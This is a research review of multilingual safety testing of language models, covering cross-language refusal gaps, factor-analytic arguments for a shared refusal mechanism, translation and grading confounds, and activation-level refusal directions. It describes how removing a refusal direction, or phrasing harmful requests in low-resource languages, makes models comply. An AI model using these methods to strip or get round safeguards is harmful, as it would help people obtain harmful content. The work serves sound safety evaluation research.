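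The English reversal is therefore evidence against the strict shared-concept account, but it is compatible with a looser version in which the model has one concept of a request to refuse but a different threshold in each language. For example, a developer could train a model to be more permissive in English if English users wanted more help with borderline questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they don't explain the mechanism.

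The equation represents this pattern with δ, which applies to all requests to a model in a given language. It can show that Grok is more permissive in English, but not whether Grok is more permissive there about fraud than about weapons.

Low-resource languages also had more requests that a model answered safely on some runs and unsafely on others, and English had the fewest. On the shared-concept account, these are requests whose scores fall near the threshold. Many weak associations could also produce mixed replies, so this pattern doesn't favour either account.

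### Which requests have the largest gaps

Large values of τ were most common in Javanese and Swahili. Excluding the anchors, τ was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Zhang and colleagues took the 100 largest values of τ, each for one request in one language, to see which kinds of harm were involved. Theft had the highest average, at 4.0, while weapons and property crime averaged 2.7, discrimination 2.2 and self-harm 1.9. They concluded that large gaps cluster in physical harms, and connected this with evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

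The result for theft comes largely from one request, about hot-wiring a car. This request accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language, and at least the Bengali version is a mistranslation. Those seven values make up about two-thirds of the total for theft. Without them, theft's average would be 2.1, slightly below discrimination's.

The averages for weapons and property crime don't depend on that request, but the property crime average comes from only three values. Weapons has 16 values, so its higher average is more credible, though the difference from discrimination is modest. The number of entries a category has in the top 100 also depends on how many requests MultiJail contains in that category. Violence has the most entries, 23, but its average is only 2.4.

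Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, and the ranking of categories stayed much the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on using English as the baseline, but every refit used the same requests, including the mistranslated ones. On XSafety, unsafe instructions and goal hijacking had the highest average τ, and both are ways of attacking a model, not physical harms.

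A request's kind of harm poorly predicts its τ. In a regression, language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in τ. Most of the remainder is unlikely to be noise, because estimates of τ from two separate halves of the data correlated at 0.90. The gaps mostly belong to particular requests in particular languages. The surface-association account would predict this if refusal depended on specific wordings, but scattered bad translations could produce the same pattern. The regression, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, also has no term for pairings of language and harm category, so a weakness confined to weapons requests in Bengali would count as unexplained.

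### One dominant factor

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why many results rise and fall together. If models that refuse weapons requests also tend to refuse fraud requests, a single factor might account for both. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for.

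On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the 3 that the researchers required to treat safety as a single dimension. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism rather than separate "safety circuits" for each topic. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they called borderline.

Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may be due to noise. The researchers simulated replies from models that differed in only one underlying quantity. The leading component accounted for 24% of the variance with one run per request and 73% with ten. They used ten runs for MultiJail but one for XSafety, so the weaker XSafety result doesn't necessarily mean that its requests involve more dimensions of safety.

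A high ratio shows that the first factor is much stronger than the second, but not how many factors there are. Parallel analysis is a stricter method that keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of those from random data of the same size. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which studies economic benchmarks for AI models, only one factor passed. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a cutoff of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against a cutoff of 1.57. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which uses a different set of benchmarks, one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components passed.

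Dominant factors are also common when the tests measure different skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 language models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on the same four benchmarks in different periods. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first eigenvalue was 15 times the second. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, it was 1.8 times the second. The samples are tiny, but they show that the ratio can depend heavily on which models are compared.

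Krakauer points out that scores could rise and fall together because models share a mechanism, because they share training data, or because later models are better at everything. Any of these explanations could also apply when refusal scores rise and fall together.

### Why one factor need not mean one mechanism

Three developers could train their models just as the surface-association account describes, with separate examples for each kind of harm and no carry-over between them. Suppose one uses 100 examples per category, another 1,000 and the third 10,000. The models with more training would be safer on weapons, fraud and everything else, so a factor analysis across the three models would find one dominant factor. That factor would be real, but it would reflect the amount of safety training rather than a mechanism inside any of the models.

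Psychologists had a similar argument about intelligence. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor was the cause. Thomson (1916) replied in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* with an experiment using dice.

Thomson invented ten "tests" whose scores were sums of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests. No die counted towards more than half of the tests, so there was no general factor. Two tests were still correlated if they had dice in common. If they use *m* and *n* dice and share *k* of them, the expected correlation is

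*r* = *k* / √(*mn*)

so tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five have a correlation of about 0.24. Thomson and some students threw the full set 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) gives a modern version, simulating 1,000 people who take 11 tests that draw on 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the results passed a standard test of whether one factor was enough. That run was fairly lucky, since the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. The essay also points out that any set of positively correlated scores will produce a leading factor on which every score depends positively, whatever caused the correlations.

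In the surface-association account, each of Thomson's dice corresponds to a learned link between some wording and refusal, and each test to a kind of harm. Requests about fraud and theft might both mention avoiding the police, while requests about fraud and privacy might both mention someone's bank account. No link needs to apply to every kind of harm. If models differed in which links they had learned, those that refused more fraud requests would also tend to refuse more theft and privacy requests, and one factor could dominate the results.

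*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this sort of overlap as hard to avoid, because any two cognitive tests share some basic processes. MultiJail has further overlap because some requests have two tags. A model's reply to a request tagged with both weapons and violence, for example, affects its score in both categories.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman. In the later versions of Thomson's theory, the mind contains a large pool of "bonds", any of which can contribute to any test. Tredoux argues that each bond is then a piece of general ability, so the theory merely divides the general factor into small parts. This is a fair point about refusal if the links work for every kind of harm. Thousands of such links would amount to a general mechanism, even if training had taught each one separately. The argument is weaker against the original dice,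 because none of them contributed to more than five of the ten tests.

Thomson's experiment showed that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones, but Thomson did not claim that it disproved general ability. Likewise, Zhang and colleagues may be right about a shared mechanism, but a dominant factor is weak evidence for one. They also cite the refusal directions that other researchers have found inside models, which are separate and more direct evidence about the mechanism.

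A more general problem is that differences between language models may not show how any one of them works. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a factor can explain differences between people without describing a cause inside any individual. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to include each individual's own processes in their statistical model.

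A factor analysis can also miss an essential mechanism. If every language model had the same refusal mechanism, that mechanism would cause no differences between the models, so the analysis could not detect it.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a factor is a cause, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this argument clearly sets out the strong assumptions behind factor models. Even if Weinberger is right, the cause within each language model could be the amount of safety training it received, which might have strengthened one shared mechanism or hundreds of separate associations.

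### How strong is the evidence for a shared mechanism?

The 61 configurations provide much less information than 61 independent subjects would. Two configurations of the same base model differed in general safety, θ, by an average of 0.044. Configurations of different base models differed by 0.465, even though the researchers compared only pairs with similar compliance rates. For studying differences between models, the sample is closer to 16 models from five developers. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats more than 100 models as necessary for a valid factor analysis.

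Zhang and colleagues refitted their item response model to the 16 base models alone. The safety rankings barely changed, English was the least safe language for six of the 16, and theft still had the highest τ. They did not report a new factor analysis, so it's unclear whether the ratio of 7.37 would hold.

Grok could also account for much of that ratio. Its eight configurations without reasoning complied far more often than most other configurations. If they did so across many kinds of harm, that contrast alone would make the categories strongly correlated. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show whether the dominant factor also appears among the other developers' models.

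Some of the evidence supports the researchers' conclusion. After accounting for the main terms in their statistical model, they checked whether requests about the same kind of harm still tended to succeed or fail together. We would expect that pattern if one developer had trained its models heavily on weapons while another had concentrated on fraud. The average remaining correlation was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, well below the usual threshold for concern of 0.2. These models therefore don't seem to specialise strongly in particular kinds of harm.

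This is better evidence than the eigenvalue ratio because it rules out some ways in which separate associations could differ between models. Separate associations are still possible, though, because developers may train on similar lists of harms in similar proportions. Their models would then differ mainly in the total amount of training, and would show no specialities even if each category had its own mechanism.

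The configurations agreed only moderately on which kinds of harm were hardest to handle safely (0.46, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Nearly all were safest on requests for personal information, but they differed widely on animal abuse, fraud and bullying. If one quantity determined how safe a model was, and each request had a fixed difficulty, the rankings should have been more alike. Noise explains some of the disagreement, because most categories had similar rates of safe replies.

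The researchers also tested how well their equation predicts the safety of replies left out of the data used to fit it. They measured the probability that it ranks a random safe reply above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they left out an entire language, the equation scored 0.875 on that language. It had no values of τ for the language, so the general safety of each model and the difficulty of each request were enough to predict most of the pattern. The shared-concept account easily explains this much regularity across languages.

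The equation did less well when the researchers left out all of one developer's models. It scored 0.834, while a simple lookup of how often the other developers' models had replied safely to the same request in the same language scored 0.863. Much of the regularity therefore comes from the requests. Some requests are hard for nearly every developer's models, perhaps because they are ambiguous, they are poorly translated, or all the developers have similar gaps in their training data. Models with quite different internal mechanisms could fail on the same requests for any of these reasons.

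### Gaps in a single model

The equation also lacks the term that would best test the surface-association account. Each τ is specific to a request and a language but shared by all the models. If one developer's safety data had no Italian examples about tax fraud, its models might comply with those requests while other developers' models refused. The shared τ would average this gap with the other models' safe replies. δ could not capture it either, because δ covers all of a model's requests in Italian, so the gap would appear only as prediction error.

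The equation's predictions of how often a model replies safely were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Some of this error is ordinary noise, but gaps peculiar to one model would also contribute to it. The term τ is much better at finding problems that many models share, such as a mistranslated request or a general lack of safety data in Javanese.

A more direct test would estimate a separate interaction for every combination of model, language and kind of harm. Safety gaps found in only one developer's models would suggest a cause in that developer's training, while gaps found in every developer's models would suggest a cause in the requests or in data that all the developers lack.

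This would take many more requests than MultiJail has. MultiJail averages 17.5 requests per cell, so at a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error of a cell's log-odds (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.8. An interaction compares four cells, so its standard error is about 1.6, which is as large as the interaction in the invented example. Running each request ten times would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few different requests.

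In M-ALERT, which has around 470 requests per cell, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.3. Friedrich and colleagues published the results for each cell for ten models, so this test is already possible for five high-resource languages. For Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the test would need a much larger benchmark than MultiJail.

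## How much of the unevenness comes from translation, comprehension and grading?

An audit can show a gap between two languages even when the model decides what to refuse in the same way in both. The translation may have changed the request, the model may have misunderstood it, the grader may have misjudged the reply, or the sample may have been too small. Translation and grading errors explain little of the unevenness on average, but more of the extreme results. Poor comprehension matters a lot for some models and languages, and small samples make most individual cells in MultiJail unreliable.

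### Translation

Zhang and colleagues scored MultiJail's translations with four automated measures, and native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The researchers compared these scores with τ, the extra difficulty of a particular request in a particular language. τ was slightly lower for translations with better automated scores, but the rank correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. For the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was −0.01.

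The true share could be somewhat larger. The automated scores agreed poorly with the native speakers' ratings (correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese), and a noisy measure of quality weakens any correlation with τ. The native speakers found no notable fault in 89% of the translations they rated, so their ratings vary too little to explain much. No native speaker rated the translations into Javanese and Swahili, the two languages where large gaps were most common.

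Translation errors affect the outliers more than the averages. Of the 50 rated translations with the most extreme gaps, six were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. One Bengali version turned illegal drugs into medicines, and one Chinese version turned a question about drugging a drink into one about stealing it. A model that answers such a request helpfully may get an unsafe grade even though there was little or nothing to refuse. The 40 worst translations had a mean τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones, but lowering their mean to 0.13 would reduce the average across the three languages by only about 0.02.

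Unedited machine translation can be much worse than this. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, most of which rely at least partly on translation from English. For LinguaSafe, rewriting by a language model and correction by people cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. For another benchmark, SafetyBench, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some of the rest.

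Differences between languages remain even when the translations seem good. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), an automated judge rated 99.6% of the translations it checked as faithful, but small versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen still had contrasting refusal patterns across languages.

Translation alone cannot explain why GPT models often do worst in Swahili or Javanese while Grok does worst in English, because every model in an audit gets the same translations.

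### Cultural differences

A perfectly translated request can still mean less, or something different, to its readers. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to look at 30 requests with flawless translations and extreme values of τ, and 12 turned out to have a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some of these referred to specifically American things, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the native speakers thought the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in tone.

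If a request is less threatening in Bengali than in English, a model with a single concept of harm might reasonably answer it in Bengali and refuse it in English. Some refusals that look uneven could therefore come from a model consistently judging requests that differ. However, the native speakers examined only outliers, so we don't know whether such mismatches are rarer among ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues treat them only as a plausible contributor to the unevenness.

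What counts as harm can also depend on local law. In the joint government test, the Canadian team graded Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues note that this copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

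Testing with translated requests can hide failures as well as create them. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, a benchmark on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. A test only in formal Indonesian would miss this. They also cite FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark based on Chinese values, on which attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also uses more devious requests, so its cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

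### Comprehension

Poor comprehension can make a model look either safer or less safe, depending on what the audit counts. Suppose a model gives these replies to 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant replies | 0 | 60 |
| *Harmful answers as a share of all replies* | 20% | 20% |
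| *One minus the refusal rate* | 20% | 80% |
| *Harmful answers as a share of coherent replies* | 20% | 50% |

The model is equally safe in both languages by the first measure. By the second measure, it is four times as unsafe in the second language, though most of that increase comes from incoherent replies that would help nobody. The third measure comes closest to showing how well the model refuses requests it understands, but researchers can calculate it only if they count incoherent replies separately.

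In the tests described in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a meaningful share of replies to mixed-language prompts neither refused nor clearly helped. The model answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of responding to it, or wrote something incoherent. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns that a lower refusal rate alone is not evidence that a model's safeguards have failed.

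*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged separately whether the answers were harmful and whether the models had understood the requests. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English but as low as zero in Yoruba, largely because the models had not understood the Yoruba requests. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages, gave harmful answers to 60% of the English requests but understood only 28% of the Yoruba ones. Its low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

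GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Failing to understand requests would have lowered that rate, so the increase probably comes from a real weakness in refusal.

The six models included the small version of Llama 3.1, which complied with most Yoruba requests in Wang and colleagues' tests. Since most of the six understood Yoruba badly, some of the answers that seemed to comply may have been useless.

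*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compares comprehension with harm for each request. Excluding copyright requests, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers about as often in lower-resource languages as in English when they understood the request, and less often when they did not. For these models, weaker comprehension seems to explain much of the apparent gain in safety outside English. Across all six open-weight models in the study, better comprehension of a language correlated with more harmful answers (0.42). The closed models showed the opposite trend (−0.39), but the evidence was weaker.

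Comprehension is also the obvious innocent explanation for Grok's reversal, in which the model was least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs that Grok had misunderstood requests, and it found them in 2.2% of the replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing those replies, along with blocked ones, changed the compliance rates by less than one percentage point:

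| Language | Misunderstood replies | Compliance before correction | Compliance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Grok would have had to misunderstand about 45% of the Bengali requests for misunderstanding to explain the whole gap between English and Bengali. The check rules out widespread confusion but not shallow understanding, because the instructions told GPT-4.1 mini to count every refusal of a harmful request as a genuine response. If Grok sometimes refused Bengali text because it looked unfamiliar or vaguely suspicious, the check would have missed those cases.

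### Grading

Most audits use another language model to grade the replies. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators on 300 replies, 30 in each language. The evaluators agreed with its safety judgments 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. But the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most languages, so they and GPT-5.2 may have missed some of the same things.

Because most replies are safe, two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over the two evaluators, kappa was 0.96 in English and 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.74 in Javanese. With only 30 replies per language, a couple of disagreements can change kappa a lot. Swahili scored higher than Chinese, so these figures aren't evidence that grading simply gets worse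 as a language's resources fall.

The choice of automated grader can change a model's measured compliance rate as much as a modest difference between languages does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the grader, GPT-4o mini's compliance rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and that of one Grok configuration rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. The three models checked this way kept the same ranking.

Disagreement between graders explains very little of τ on average, with a rank correlation of about 0.10. As with translation, the outliers are more suspect, because automated graders disagreed on 17.7% of replies for the 100 most extreme gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

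The joint government test found larger problems with automated grading. Its automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. These disagreements are about as large as the safety gaps between English and the other languages, which were at most 10 to 15 points. If Vij and colleagues had used only the automated judge, they could have reported false gaps or missed real ones.

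Disagreements most often arose when a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. Most disagreements outside English concerned jailbreaking, while those in English mainly concerned privacy. This is a serious problem for studying how language and kind of harm interact, because a judge that is too lenient about one kind of harm in one language produces a pattern that researchers might mistake for a gap in safety training.

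People are not a perfect standard either. Some annotators in the joint test changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Small samples and single runs

MultiJail has about 17 requests per cell. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of *n* requests, the standard error of that proportion is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a failure rate of 20% and 17 requests, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40%. The categories vary in size and 17 is only the average, so estimates for cells with fewer requests are even less certain. A standard error of 2 points would require 400 requests per cell, which is close to what M-ALERT has.

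Comparing only the best and worst languages makes the problem worse. Suppose a model's true failure rate for one kind of harm is 20% in all ten languages, and results are independent across languages. With MultiJail's sample sizes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 29 percentage points between the safest and least safe languages. Using the same requests in every language reduces this gap somewhat, but a table of 180 cells will still contain some large gaps caused by chance.

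*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests that would shift power, checks how much of the variation across languages could be due to chance. For each model, the researchers measured the range of refusal rates across eight languages, then shuffled the language labels within each prompt to see how wide the range would be if language made no difference. Only the excess over that chance range is evidence of a language effect. The same check would be easy to run on most of the older audits.

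Models also give different replies to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's word choice varies. Each reply was classed as refusal, partial help or compliance, and 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one of these verdicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from all 20 replies 92.5% of the time.

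This instability depends on the kind of harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. An audit with one run per request will therefore measure some categories much less reliably than others. Repeated runs reduce this noise, as Zhang and colleagues' simulation showed, but they can't make up for having so few different requests in a cell.

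### A test in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The measure was how often a model gave an unsafe reply to a translated request after replying safely to the English version:

P(unsafe in language *L* | safe in English)

Excluding requests that already fail in English separates the effect of translation from a general lack of safety. The average rate ranged from 21.9% for one model to 44.4% for another.

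These rates don't measure the size of language gaps. If a model gave unsafe replies at random to 20% of requests in every language, its rate on this measure would also be 20%, even though language made no difference. The measure also leaves out requests that a model answers unsafely in English and safely in another language, so it could not reveal a reversal like Grok's.

The models broadly agreed on which language families were least safe. In January, Welo Data (2026), the language-data company that presented Migone's earlier results, called this pattern systematic and reported the largest increases in unsafe replies for the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families. Migone's October paper is more cautious because the shared ordering is confounded with degenerate translations, which are too faulty to convey the request properly. The families that seem least safe may simply be the ones with the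 worst translations.

The differences between models are more robust. Some models had more trouble than others with particular language families, and this variation remained significant under every control Migone applied. Since the models received the same translations, the variation probably comes from the models themselves, though that could include how well each one handles poor translations.

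Migone also compared three reasonable ways of conditioning on a safe English reply, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies. Nine of the ten models changed overall rank depending on the method. A single such ranking is therefore not enough to support a claim that one model is safer than another across languages.

### Which gaps remain

Grok's reversal holds up fairly well under all of these checks. Its English rate was 9.7 points above its Bengali rate, with a standard error from sampling requests of at most about 3 points. Misunderstanding was rare, and the researchers confirmed the grades when they read pairs of replies themselves. The reversal also appeared on XSafety, which used Google Translate where MultiJail used human translators, so it doesn't depend on one set of translations. Unfamiliar text might still make Grok more cautious, but that would be a difference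 in how it refuses across languages.

Poor translation also cannot explain most of ChatGPT's 28.3% compliance rate in Bengali in 2023. The audit counted incoherent replies separately, so they did not inflate the figure. Native speakers later rated 40 translations as poor or unintelligible across Chinese, Thai and Bengali combined. Even if all 40 had been in Bengali and each had caused a false failure, they would account for less than half of the Bengali rate.

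The best-supported gap for a single combination of language and harm is Llama 3's failure on tax fraud in Italian. There were enough requests that chance is unlikely to explain it, and Llama 3 handles Italian well. Llama 3.1 almost never failed on the same translations with the same automated grader. A bad translation or a lenient grader would probably have affected both versions, so the most likely cause is a change in the model.

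Most of the finer detail in MultiJail is unreliable. Its cells are too small to establish, for example, that a particular model is weak on weapons in Bengali, and many of its most extreme gaps involve doubtful translations or disputed grades. The shared ranking of language families in Migone's data is no more reliable. The differences that remain are mainly between languages within a model, and between models given the same text. The strict shared-concept account is compatible with a model that understands Bengali poorly, but it is harder to reconcile with Grok's results in English and Llama 3's in Italian, where poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

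## Is the refusal signal inside the model the same in every language?

The refusal signal is nearly the same across languages in which a model refuses reliably. Researchers can measure it in German and use it to control refusal in Korean. They have more trouble finding it in languages where the model rarely refuses, such as Bashkir, though the few refusals there seem to depend on the same signal. Languages differ more in how strongly a harmful request activates this signal.

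### How researchers find a refusal direction

Researchers usually compare a set of harmful requests with a set of harmless ones by a method called difference in means. With every activation taken from the same point in the network, the direction is

*r* = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

Averaging cancels out most of what varies from one request to the next, such as the topic, and keeps what differs between the two sets. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

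This is only a correlation. The harmful requests might be blunter or shorter than the harmless ones, and *r* would include those differences too. Two causal tests check whether the direction affects refusal. In a removal test, researchers delete the part of each activation that lies along *r* and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. In an addition test, they shift activations along *r* and see whether the model refuses requests it would otherwise answer.

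Arditi and colleagues ran both tests in English, and in each of their 13 models they found a direction that passed. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The result was striking because refusal could have depended on many of an activation's thousands of dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues called this a refusal direction for convenience and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Difference in means can't easily separate these possibilities, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests that go into the average.

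### One direction across 14 languages

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the English requests from Arditi and colleagues into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Before averaging, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse, based on the probable first word of its reply.

The researchers began by removing the English direction while models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi) responded to requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language, even in Yoruba, where the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 already complied with 57% of requests before the removal and complied with 87% after it. They then repeated the test on three models with directions measured in German, Chinese and Thai. Each direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had previously refused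 reliably. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

The addition test gave matching results. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the similarity between different languages' refusal directions. They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was consistently high around the depth in the network where the refusal direction was most effective, so removing one language's direction removes most of another's.

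The similarity between the directions in different languages is weaker evidence than the causal tests. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two sets differ in style as well as harmfulness. Because every language had translations of the same two sets, this difference in style could also produce parallel directions. But it would not explain why removing a direction measured in Thai stops a model from refusing in German.

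The transfer counts against an extreme version of the surface-association account, in which each language has its own refusal mechanism. It doesn't distinguish between the other two accounts, because both predict a shared direction.

### Separation between harmful and harmless requests

Llama 3.1 complied with 29% of these requests in Korean and 2% in English, despite the shared refusal direction. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor separation between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. These activations form two distinct clusters in English, but in other languages the clusters are closer together or overlap, and the harmful requests that the model answers lie between them.

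Those requests seem to fall just short of triggering a refusal. When the researchers shifted Llama 3.1's activations on them towards its activations on refused requests, the model refused all of them in German, Russian and Thai, and 79% in Korean.

To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group, and *b* the average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

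*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score for a language is the average over all its requests. A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, while a score of 0 means that requests are no closer to their own group than to the other. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English, roughly what we would see if the other group were twice as far away as a request's own. In German it scored 0.22, which corresponds to the other group being only 28% farther away.

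English had the highest score in all three models that the researchers measured, but the scores predict compliance much better in Gemma 2 than in Llama 3.1:

| Language | Llama 3.1 (8B): silhouette | Llama 3.1 (8B): compliance | Gemma 2 (9B): silhouette | Gemma 2 (9B): compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
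| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Gemma 2 complies with harmful requests more often in languages where they are less separated from harmless ones. In Llama 3.1, however, German has the lowest silhouette score but is the second safest language, while Yoruba has the second-highest score but is by far the least safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is high because its harmful requests form a compact group, even though that group is poorly separated from the harmless one.

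The formula allows this because it uses only the ratio of the distances. If every distance in Yoruba were half as long, the silhouette score would stay the same. But a refusal mechanism with a fixed threshold would respond much less, because the harmful requests would not lie as far along the refusal direction. The distance between the averages may therefore matter more than how cleanly the groups separate.

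*Decided Upstream, Written Late* measures that length in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indic languages. The researchers paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, which largely removes differences in style, and translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the direction from harmless to harmful had a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indic languages. However, the distance between the harmless and harmful averages was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the others, so the signal pointed in nearly the same direction but was a third or more weaker.

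The signal may be so similar across languages because the model represents the requests in a fairly language-neutral form at that depth. A simple classifier could identify a request's language from its activation 99.6% of the time near the start of the network, 40% in the middle and 96% near the end, compared with 17% for guessing.

The model separates harmful from harmless requests in every language, and in that sense the researchers are right to conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. But a weaker harm signal could still explain why the model refuses less often in some languages, and their own causal test suggests this. When they strengthened the signal throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indic requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful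 requests.

They also found a possible weak point later in the network. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indic language. By the end it shared zero to two, about as many as chance would produce. A harm signal that all the languages share may therefore pass through different experts in each language before the model writes a refusal. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers describe it only as a candidate explanation for the gap.

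### Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues tested only one language with very few refusals, Yoruba, so they could say little about such languages in general. Refusal directions measured in Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They transferred somewhat better in Gemma 2, which refuses more often in Yoruba.

Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The top row of this table shows the normal compliance rates, in per cent, and the others show the rates after removal of a direction measured in each language:

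| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

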